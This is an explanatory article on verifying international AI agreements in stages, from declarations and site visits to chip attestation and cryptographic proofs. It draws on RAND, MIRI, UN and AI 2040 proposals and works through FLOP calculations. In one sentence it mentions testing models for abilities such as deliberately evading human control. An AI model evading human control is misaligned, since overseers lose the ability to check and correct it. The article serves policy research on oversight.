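# Verifying AI agreements in stages, from declarations to hardware-backed guarantees

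## What verification by stages means

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping to the rules. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would introduce it in stages. States would begin with checks that exist today, such as written declarations and visits to data centres, and add checks that rely on special features of computer chips, or on cryptography, once engineers have made them work. No such regime appears to be in force between states as of December 2026. A US-Chinese channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor their later understanding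 on military AI. The evidence on staged verification therefore comes from published designs, prototypes and the history of arms control.

### Why rivals want checks before limits

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), starts from the worry that a state that slows its own AI development while a rival continues may lose ground for little benefit. For some risks, the paper adds, restraint by one side alone would hurt that side and do little to reduce the danger, because the other side could still build the dangerous system.

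Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) draws this comparison and argues that detecting cheating reliably can make possible deals that neither side would otherwise sign. It cites as precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded after new ways of verifying missiles had made more agreements realistic.

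Weak checks leave much of the dilemma in place. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by Mauricio Baker, the RAND paper's lead author, explains why. If both sides know the checks are weak, each risks less by cheating and has more reason to cheat first, in case the other does. A side that cheats is also more likely to complete the violation before anyone intervenes.

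Verification does not create a shared interest in restraint where there is none, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. It also does not show that the rule being verified is a good one. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a state confirms beyond doubt that a rival trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, but this does not establish whether a model of that size is safe.

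### Why the checks fall on chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in minutes, so most verification proposals check the chips that provide compute, which are physical goods.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five technical reasons for focusing on compute. Developers of the most capable models need very large amounts of it. Big clusters of chips are hard to hide. Governments can withhold chips, which they cannot do with ideas. Compute comes in units that inspectors can count. Chip production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

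Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium for similar reasons. Baker writes that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb, and that the material is rare and gives off radiation. Chips have no signature as distinctive as radiation, but a large cluster gives off heat and draws a lot of power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists both as ways of finding a hidden site.

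The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a run, or may not carry it out at all. Such a threshold is only a proxy for danger, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, acknowledges. The paper suggests that states would ideally approve dangerous projects on the strength of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but the science is too undeveloped for that, so it uses compute instead. The proxy may also get worse with time. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms will draw much more capability from the same number of operations and that developers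 will learn to spread one training run over many small sites. They also warn that the best consumer graphics cards come close to specialised AI chips, and an agreement may not cover those cards.

### An example agreement

Suppose that two rival states agree to declare in advance any training run above 10^26 FLOP. This rule follows the reference case in Daley's article, in which the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a threshold in advance and have them monitored. Daley does not specify the threshold, so the 10^26 figure is illustrative, like every other number in this example. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs known in 2024 at around 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that figure.

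One of the two states declares a site with 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the site gets 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A run that uses the whole site therefore reaches the threshold in about 29 days. The site could complete twelve such runs in a year. A hidden site with a tenth of the chips, each working at the same rate, would need about 290 days to complete one.

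The 40 per cent efficiency figure affects whether the site's owner has anything to declare. An observer who knows how many chips the site has and sees them busy for 29 days still cannot tell whether the total exceeds the declaration threshold without knowing how efficiently they are working. At 30 per cent, the site has performed about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and its owner had nothing to declare. At 50 per cent, the total is about 1.25 × 10^26, well over the threshold. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's proper efficiency among the field's unsolved research problems.

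### Correctness and completeness

The declaring state could mislead its rival by stating something false or by leaving something out. The terms used in AI proposals for this come from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it covers everything the agreement required the state to declare. The IAEA (2013) said it has both the right and the obligation to verify correctness and completeness together, so that other states can trust that nobody is diverting declared material or running undeclared nuclear activities.

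In practice, the IAEA's inspectors first checked whether a state's initial report was correct, and only then whether it was complete. According to the agency's own bulletin, no one can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. This left room for concealment. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the IAEA uncovered its secret programme only in 1991. In 1995, according to the US Department of Energy's chronology (2021), the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards should test declarations for completeness as well as correctness.

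Harack and colleagues apply the pair directly to AI. They want states to use intelligence to double-check that declarations are "correct and complete". Baker and colleagues make finer distinctions, and the example shows why. Suppose the declaring state reports one 29-day run at its site and nothing else all year. Its rival will want to know whether the run used the declared model, code and number of operations, which is a matter of correctness. It will also want to know what the same 100,000 chips did on the other 336 days, and whether the declaration omits a second site. Both are matters of completeness, but they call for different work. Checking the other 336 days means accounting for how chips at a known site were used. A second site could be anywhere in the country, and even careful checks at the declared site won't reveal it.

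### Four stages

The methods in the literature fall roughly into four stages.

1. Declarations and data exchange. A declaration is a party's own statement of its chips, sites or training runs. Data exchange is the regular sharing of records, such as chip purchases or power use, that the other party can compare with the declarations.

2. Site visits. Inspectors get physical access to a data centre, a chip factory or a laboratory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification paper has them counting chips, examining them for tampering and setting up cameras that stay behind.

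3. Chip attestation and location checks. Attestation is a signed statement about a chip's identity, software or configuration, which the chip produces with a secret key held inside it. A location check estimates where a chip is, usually from how long it takes to answer a trusted server.

4. Recomputation and cryptographic proofs. In recomputation, trusted machines run part of a declared workload again to see whether the results match. The declaring state first hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes data (a model's weights, for instance, the numbers that training produces) without revealing it, so that it cannot swap in other data afterwards. A cryptographic proof is a mathematical certificate that a stated computation took place, which the other party can check without repeating the work. In the plain wording of Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*,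 cryptography can show an outsider "that something happened" while giving away nothing about the weights or data.

States use national technical means alongside all four. These are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites, which it uses without the other side's help. Baker notes that the first American-Soviet nuclear arms treaties had no other form of verification.

The stages are numbered by how ready their methods are, which is a poor guide to how much a state must expose. A site visit needs little new technology, but it puts a rival's inspectors inside the building. A cryptographic proof of an entire training run, if someone could produce one at that scale, would give the rival more evidence of compliance while exposing less sensitive information.

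The four stages also simplify proposals that group and order the methods in other ways. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by whether they need no cooperation from the suspected state, access to its sites, or rules on hardware design. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", including chip features, sensors outside the chips and staff interviews. They regard the layers as largely independent, so that a full version of any one could verify compliance without the rest. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include American, Chinese and European researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and presents the three as complementary. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would put cryptographic audit trails at the start, alongside self-reporting.

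The order of stages three and four is open to doubt. Some leading chips already have security features that can support attestation, but Harack and colleagues expect that it would take several years to design new features, manufacture the chips and install enough of them to matter. They estimate that separate devices on a data centre's network cables might take only months of concentrated effort, and these could produce the commitments that a later check relies on. If they are right, some forms of recomputation could arrive before chips with new attestation features.

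### Three views of the order

On the gradual view, states should start with whatever they can agree on now. Baker recommends an "initial, incomplete verification system" with legal powers and precedents that let states close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. Advanced on-chip methods will take years to develop and spread, so an incremental approach has to begin with other methods.

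On the inspection-first view, verification should include intrusive access from the start. The clearest statement of this view is the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous advances in capability. A first stage of unverified declarations is of little use when the agreement is meant to stop something and the parties do not trust each other.

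Sceptics doubt that limits on AI should rest on verification at all, or at least as heavily as they do in the other two views. Daley's version of this view is that the familiar problems of verification interact, so that progress on one can make another worse.

Specialists disagree largely about what each stage can establish, especially whether verifiers can learn much about completeness without broad access. They also disagree about how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation, such as the example agreement, if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. That judgement allows for hard cases such as scattered training and secret military use, so a narrow rule about one very large declared site may be easier to verify. The UN board collected other specialists' estimates for hardware-based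 verification between states, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

The remaining dispute is over what happens to a weak first stage once it is in place. Negotiators can include an advancement clause, a treaty term that says when and how the agreement moves to its next stage, but the parties still have to act on it. Baker is encouraged by the nuclear record, where each of the strongest verification systems followed a weaker one. But this doesn't show how many other weak systems never became stronger.

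## The case for starting with weak checks and strengthening them

Baker recommended starting with an incomplete system after comparing AI with nuclear arms control. For each main obstacle to verifying AI training, he asked whether a nuclear verification system had been adopted and worked despite a similar or greater one. Owners of AI chips will fear spies and saboteurs, checks will cost money and interrupt work, and governments lack the laws and precedents that inspectors would rely on. Baker concludes that if states prepare, each of these obstacles would be reduced to a level they have managed before.

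Engineers can do much of the preparation on secrecy and cost by developing private, secure and affordable ways to check chips. To establish the legal powers and precedents that engineering does not supply, Baker wants states to set up a limited system early, with "flexible authorities" and methods that can grow. Engineers would meanwhile work on the checks still missing.

The first version of the example agreement might cover only sites with at least 100,000 chips and rely on a written declaration and one visit a year. If the text already allowed inspectors to visit smaller sites and bring new instruments, a joint committee could tighten the checks within weeks of a frightening accident. Without those provisions, the two governments would first have to negotiate and ratify a new agreement.

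Article VII of the model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* shows how negotiators might word an agreement whose checks can change over time. A technical secretariat would choose and update the verification methods, which range from inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to on-chip mechanisms and repeat runs of declared workloads. The treaty is much stricter than anything Baker proposes for a first step, since it requires continuous on-site checks, but the same wording could serve a modest agreement. Some supporters of strict treaties also expect to reach them in stages. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an appendix on a staged implementation that "slowly builds from the current world".

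### Some methods exist and others need research

The simplest argument for starting with weak checks is that the strong ones do not work yet. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them in. An article in War on the Rocks describes computing resources as the most straightforward thing to monitor. Data centres would hand over logs of how they have used their machines, and chips that can attest to their own use would be "a further step".

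David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that if states agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. On this account, a crude check is enough to police a crude rule such as "everything off", while advanced checks make it possible to permit some uses of a site and forbid others, so states would give up less by agreeing.

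Baker and colleagues give the most systematic account of which checks are ready. Their six layers fall into three groups: features inside the chips, devices outside them, and methods that rely on people. They describe readiness in words rather than scores, so the table's order, from most to least ready, is an interpretation of their descriptions.

| Layer | Reason to expect early use | What holds it back |
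|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents, and ready to implement | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Has precedents, and a state may be able to act alone | More adversarial, hard for third parties to verify |
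| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Could go into existing data centres | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate trusted computers |
| Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips | Could go into existing data centres | Technical, logistical and security problems; the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Security features inside the chips | Some versions are already commonplace | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges; owners may have to replace insecure chips |

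The implied order is to start with methods that rely on people, then add devices around existing chips, and then build features into new chips. Among the devices, it is uncertain whether sensors or taps should come first, because both still face unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has made substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could give "some assurances" with little preparation.

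This differs from the four stages described earlier, where people other than inspectors hardly appear. The difference matters for completeness because, in the example agreement, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, and a tip from any of them could expose it. No device at the declared site could do that. The layers that are most ready to use could therefore help with the hardest problem, finding hidden sites, although nobody can say how often they would succeed. Chip features are the furthest from being trustworthy, yet Baker and colleagues think they could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error. Their ratings draw on published work and 18 interviews with experts, and the working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

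Shih and colleagues likewise find that verification mechanisms vary in maturity. Their three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, could therefore become available at different times. A visit and a cryptographic proof can support each other even if the proof comes years later. Shih and colleagues also want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "train responsibly" could become "no run above 10^26 FLOP without notice".

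The argument from readiness depends on the missing methods being developed, and somebody has to pay for that research before any treaty creates a demand for it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues for paying early. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the harms, but they still want the US government to speed up research on verification between parties that distrust each other. Their test for every recommendation is that it should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. Verification research does well on this test because funding it does not commit a government to any limit.

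Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes the same case, though the firm has a commercial interest because it builds verification tools. The paper calls for many teams to build competing designs and for a red team to try to break them. The red team would control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes. Amodo cites Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, as a precedent.

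Independent testing is especially important here because both parties to an agreement have to trust the result. A device that American engineers designed, built and tested alone might work perfectly and still be useless in an agreement with China. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. Without such research, they might be unable to move to the later stages even when the technology is ready.

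### Declarations as a baseline

Later checks need something to compare their results with. A chip may prove its identity with a signed message, but inspectors learn little from the message unless they have a list of the chips that should exist. Similarly, recomputation needs a declared workload to rerun, and a location check needs a declared location.

The same holds for completeness. A verifier cannot identify an undeclared use without knowing what the other side has declared.

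Part of the staged order therefore follows from how the methods depend on one another, and would hold even if all of them were ready tomorrow. In his earlier study, Baker also expects that inspectors would have to visit sites to confirm that verification mechanisms are present on the chips and that nobody has tampered with them. Chip attestation would then depend on site visits, so a state that refused the visits could not offer convincing attestation instead.

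An early start also helps because records are easier to keep than to reconstruct. Suppose the declaring state in the example buys its 100,000 chips after data exchange has begun. The seller's records and the buyer's declaration can then be checked against each other, and if 5,000 chips were diverted on the way to the site, the two totals would differ. If the exchange instead begins five years after the purchase, owners may have resold, moved or scrapped some of the chips, and the first declaration has to rest largely on the state's own account.

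Much of the information that early checks would need already exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China have all introduced rules requiring AI developers to document and report what their systems can do, though it adds that such reports do not replace outside oversight. Governments also have their own reasons to watch chip sales. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American export-control agency keep track of sales of US chips. It lists this among measures for competing with China, so Beijing may not accept the resulting records as a neutral basis for an agreement.

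This argument is weak because it depends on an honest first list. If a state omits a second site in the first year, every later check that starts from the declaration will confirm the declared site and miss the other. Stronger attestation would only make it more certain that the 100,000 declared chips were what the state said they were. Only sources the state does not control, such as suppliers' records, satellites or informants, could correct the omission. A baseline built from both the buyer's and the seller's records of each sale is therefore much more useful than one built from the owner's declaration alone.

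### Legal powers and working habits

Baker suggests that a limited system would also let governments find out, while the stakes are low, that a method's costs and security risks are acceptable. The nuclear powers similarly inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Current proposals for American and Chinese cooperation begin several steps below that. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect and mitigate dangerous AI capabilities. Officials could do this through the dialogue between the two governments, and less sensitive topics could go to "Track II" meetings of people outside government. Carnegie thinks one of the most valuable subjects would be how each side tests models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. The Institute for Progress proposes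 that the US government use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

Exchanges like these are confidence-building measures and verify nothing, but they can settle questions that would otherwise go unresolved until the agreement's first crisis. In the example, the two states would have to agree on what counts as one training run, whether resuming a paused run counts as starting a second, and which official receives the notice. Officials will probably answer such questions faster if they have already spent two years comparing their test methods.

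It is less clear whether the habit carries over to sensitive matters. Sharing a test for dangerous biological knowledge benefits both sides, so each would do it even while planning to cheat on something else. Admitting a rival's inspectors to a data centre has drawbacks that friendly talks don't remove. The argument is strongest when the early exchange produces something usable, such as a legal power, a trained inspector or an agreed data format, rather than only goodwill, which a change of government can erase.

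### Starting with the less intrusive steps

States are more likely to accept a check if it reveals little. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A list of large data centres is a modest request by comparison. Inexpensive, discreet checks also suit present politics. Baker wrote in 2023 that AI security tended to be a relatively low priority, so states were less willing to accept the burden of verification than they had been for nuclear weapons. He thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

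Ordering checks by intrusiveness gives a different sequence from ordering them by readiness. Both put declarations first, but they place site visits differently. Visits come second in order of readiness because they are available now. Because they are intrusive, they should come late in a gradual build-up, perhaps even after cryptographic methods. A government that will not admit inspectors may then have to wait for technology that does not exist yet, and inspectors may have to install it. Harack and colleagues discuss the underlying problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. Research that eases this trade-off would help a gradual build-up more than additional declarations would.

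Negotiators can also choose a rule that weak checks can support. Wasil and colleagues argue that states may be much more likely to agree on rules they can verify reliably. The War on the Rocks article describes how nuclear negotiators failed to ban all tests and instead signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification.

According to Baker's study, weak checks give each side more reason to cheat first. The choice of rule partly addresses this problem, because the incentive depends on what a cheater would gain. The example agreement only requires states to declare training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A state that hid such a run would gain some secrecy, but its rival would not have given up any training, so the rival would not fall far behind by complying. If the agreement banned those runs instead, a state that cheated undetected could gain months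 of development over a rival that had stopped. Weak checks are therefore defensible for a declaration rule but dangerous for a ban, which also means that states will gain only modest safety from the agreements that suit weak checks best.

### Plan A as a timetable

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, gives dates for a build-up of checks. Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors describe its central proposal, Plan A, as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Under Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in every field, until 2040. *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements (Hamamoto, 2026), reports that the authors who gave estimates put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3 and 15 per cent.

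The steps and figures in the table follow Hamamoto, except those in the undated row. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Date in the scenario | Verification step | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2029, at the start | Large owners and their suppliers publicly declare major purchases and sales; each side sends inspectors; all new training pauses | Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million |
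| 2029, by the end | Both sides fit devices in each other's data centres to verify that no new training is happening | Each side is confident that the other hides no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute |
| Within a year of the first declarations | Smaller owners account for their chips | Every company with more than 0.001 per cent of world compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents |
| 2030 | AI research restarts with almost all of it open to view, while the use of finished models stays private | Members of a multilateral consortium |
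| Later, undated | Chips carry cryptographic software with which either state could halt them | Chips under the agreement |

Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of the scenario, describes the last of these steps in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He says only that it would come "eventually".

Plan A phases in its verification technology but stops all new training from the start, which is a far larger political concession than the example agreement requires. In the first year, it relies on paperwork, visits and simple devices. The halt on training simplifies these checks because inspectors do not have to work out whether a site reached 10^26 FLOP or settle the dispute over 30 or 50 per cent efficiency. They only have to distinguish training from inference (running finished models), which the plan still allows, and they use the retrofitted devices for this.

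A percentage of chips covered means little without the total. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, the total in the scenario is about 280 million. Hamamoto reports that investigators cannot trace about 1 per cent of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and because owners had decommissioned some chips. Investigators later use satellite images to find about half of these chips. The other half would be roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which the two governments try to recover by offering cash and amnesties.

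The chips in the example agreement are about as fast as an H100. Suppose that one state secretly held a hundredth of the missing 1.4 million, or 14,000 chips, and ran them at 40 per cent efficiency:

14,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (5.6 × 10^18) ≈ 18 million seconds, or about 207 days

A state could therefore complete an undeclared run above the example's threshold in seven months, even with 99.5 per cent of the world's chips accounted for. This matters less for Plan A, which aims to prevent superintelligence, because building it would presumably take much larger runs. If a rule's threshold is fixed, the acceptable share of missing chips has to shrink as the world's stock grows.

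Requiring smaller companies to account for their chips too matters in the same calculation. The run that takes 10,000 chips about 290 days would take a company with 2,800 chips nearly three years, although several small owners could still pool their chips.

Alexander is not worried about ordinary phones and personal computers. He writes that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and that by Plan A's estimate one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Harack and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions about decentralised training.

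In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in "white sites", data centres that American auditors can check. That figure is a share of China's chips, whereas the 1 per cent in the table is a limit on hidden compute.

The dates depend on how long the devices take to develop. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief news summary, gives one to two years for the verification technology. For the devices to be in data centres by the end of 2029, engineers would have to start by 2028 at the latest and possibly in 2027, before the two governments in the scenario have agreed on anything. Harack and colleagues expect verification to take five years of serious effort, but their task is harder because it includes secret military use, while Plan A's first devices only have to show that known sites are not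 training. The same summary mentions an assumption that developers would need ten years to build up computing power that nobody can track. If that is right, verification that takes fifteen years to build up would arrive too late to be of use.

Site visits are the most politically vulnerable step in the timetable. In another branch of *AI 2040*, negotiations fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. In the Plan A branch, both governments agree. They change their minds because they fear what an uncontrolled race would bring, but no sequence of smaller checks leads up to that change.

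Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, has since moved closer to a gradual start. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on an interview with him, he now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match it. The notes list domestic measures such as chip tracking, whistleblower protection and limits on the share of compute that companies spend on research. American officials could begin without Beijing's consent, and they would get practice checking American companies before they had to check Chinese ones. But China would have to believe that the American rules were real, so the two states would still face the problem of verification when the United States made its invitation.

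### What the gradual view has to show

The case for a gradual build-up depends on the early stages providing some security of their own. They must give a state information it did not already have from its satellites and spies, and they must make cheating harder. A declaration of the example site's 29-day run would probably add information, because satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment but not how many operations the chips performed or which model they trained. Suppliers' records and whistleblower programmes would make it harder to equip a second site. The early stages would fail to provide security if they made a government so confident that it stopped looking for what the other side had left out.

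States that start with weak checks also need the later stages to follow. Baker leaves open whether they will, with the condition "if and when the political will arises". In his nuclear cases, that will sometimes came from a failure, and governments greatly strengthened inspections only after Iraq had nearly built a weapon. They had time because every secret programme that inspectors missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The training run in the example agreement takes 29 days. If states strengthen their checks only after someone has evaded them, the model will already exist before they begin to negotiate, and anyone with a copy of its weights can hide them far more easily than a reactor.

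## The case for intrusive inspection first

Other specialists conclude from the same 29 days that a weak first stage is too risky. If one undetected run could produce a dangerous model, the checks have to be strong from the day a limit takes effect, whether or not the technology is ready. Inspectors with wide access to data centres would make up for the missing tools. As engineers finished those tools, states could withdraw some inspectors and let owners use more of their chips.

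Starting with intrusive inspection reverses the gradual order. A government exposes the most on the first day, and technology later makes equally strict checks cheaper and less intrusive.

The technical case comes from Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024). They found that most verification methods needed years of research, but judged that states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because increased access "can often substitute" for immature technology.

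In making this judgement, Scher and Thiergart assume a great deal of political will, similar to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. They also assume that the cheat is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Against such a state, they want verification to make violations far harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A 100-fold slowdown would stretch the 29-day run in the example agreement to about eight years.

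### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart examine three goals an agreement might have. For each goal, the table lists one method that relies on access and one that relies on new technology. The times are their estimates, counted from November 2024.

| Goal | Low-technology method | High-technology method | Time to develop the high-technology method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Owners register their chips; inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none leave | Chips, or small processors attached to them, report their own location | 2–4 years for chips that answer distant servers |
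| Show that known chips are not doing a large training run | Inspectors read the code the chips are running, or confirm that the power is off | Trusted machines rerun parts of the declared work, or a secure processor beside each chip monitors it | 1–5 years for reruns, 2–5 years for secure processors |
| Confirm that a tested model is the one in use | Inspectors watch the tests alongside the developer's staff | A protected area of the chip runs agreed test code and produces a fingerprint of the model | 1–4 years |

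Counting chips is the easiest substitution, but inspectors would have to cover fairly small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a cheating state could split a run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. The state could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 per cent. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for suspicious buildings. They also recommend that states gather their chips into fewer places, where cameras and guards could watch them.

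The second goal shows most clearly what a state gives up. Reading code requires no new technology, but it may reveal the design and weights of a country's best model. Letting inspectors into the building would not be enough because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

Some methods need less access than reading all the code and less technology than secure chips. One is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips that only run a finished text model can work in small groups and send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore hinder large training runs by letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. Scher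 and Thiergart think existing network equipment, visits and cameras would be enough to enforce this without inspectors seeing any code.

At the example site, each group of 128 chips would work at this rate:

128 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5.12 × 10^16 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (5.12 × 10^16) ≈ 2 billion seconds, or about 62 years

A single group could not realistically reach the example's threshold. But with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would need only about 226 days, so inspectors would have to combine slow connections with other checks. Slow connections would also hamper permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video, and the method would fail if developers learned to train across them.

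Inspectors could also use a short period of heavy access to avoid a long one. While the site did its usual approved work, they would read the code and record the site's power use and network traffic. Afterwards they would watch only those measurements, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method could be ready within two years, although nobody knows how stable such patterns would be.

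Access helps least with the third goal. An inspector may confirm that the developer is testing the right model and still learn little about how dangerous it is, because the tests are poor. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### A treaty built on access

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, applies this reasoning to a near-halt in AI development. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs free of oversight. It would also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, because many existing models are already public and no government can recall them.

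The ban applies from one hundredth of the example agreement's threshold. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more computation than that. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to allow for better algorithms.

A low limit also means inspectors have to look more often. The example site performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so it would reach 10^24 in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. A hidden site with a tenth of the chips would take less than three days. Yearly or even weekly visits could not enforce the limit, which is why the draft requires continuous verification on site.

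For a run that needs approval, the developer would show officials the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it began. They would also check that the run used only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

The draft covers any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with fewer chips could therefore break the ban only very slowly. Owners of covered clusters would keep their property, but they might have to move small clusters into a larger monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

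The treaty text gives states 120 days to find, register and gather all covered clusters. The timetable in an appendix to the same paper is slower. Authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest would take two years. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters, which the paper says may be quite difficult to find. Large clusters matter more in the first weeks because they can reach the limit within hours or days.

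Article VII lists the inspectors, cameras, on-chip mechanisms and repeat runs mentioned earlier, along with measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing. Some of the on-chip mechanisms could switch chips off remotely. The list includes methods from all four stages, and the treaty does not set the order in which states should introduce them. The choice would fall to a Coalition Technical Body, which does the job of the Technical Secretariat in the version published for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

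Under Article III, the technical body could replace one verification method with another without a new treaty, but the United States and China could each veto the change. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days, but not the verification methods. Either country could therefore block a new tool it disliked, so the power to update methods does not guarantee that they will be updated.

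### Closing data centres and reopening them

Article VII also requires owners to switch their chips off if no available method is good enough. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. Similarly, under Article VI, factories would have to stop producing AI chips if officials could not track their output, and could restart once tracking was possible.

The MIRI draft puts into treaty form the earlier argument that a pause agreed today might close data centres until better tools let them reopen. Under the draft, a site that nobody can check stands idle at its owner's expense, which gives the owner a strong reason to help develop the tools needed to check it. In a gradual agreement, the site would keep running and the rival would bear the risk.

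The example site might reopen in steps, starting with its power off, which inspectors can confirm without seeing any code. After technicians slowed the connections between groups of chips, the owner could run existing text models. Once inspectors had recorded the normal pattern of power use, fewer of them would need to stay. Secure chips could eventually allow monitoring from a distance. This sequence is an illustration, but the draft also predicts that finer control will allow more uses and fewer inspections.

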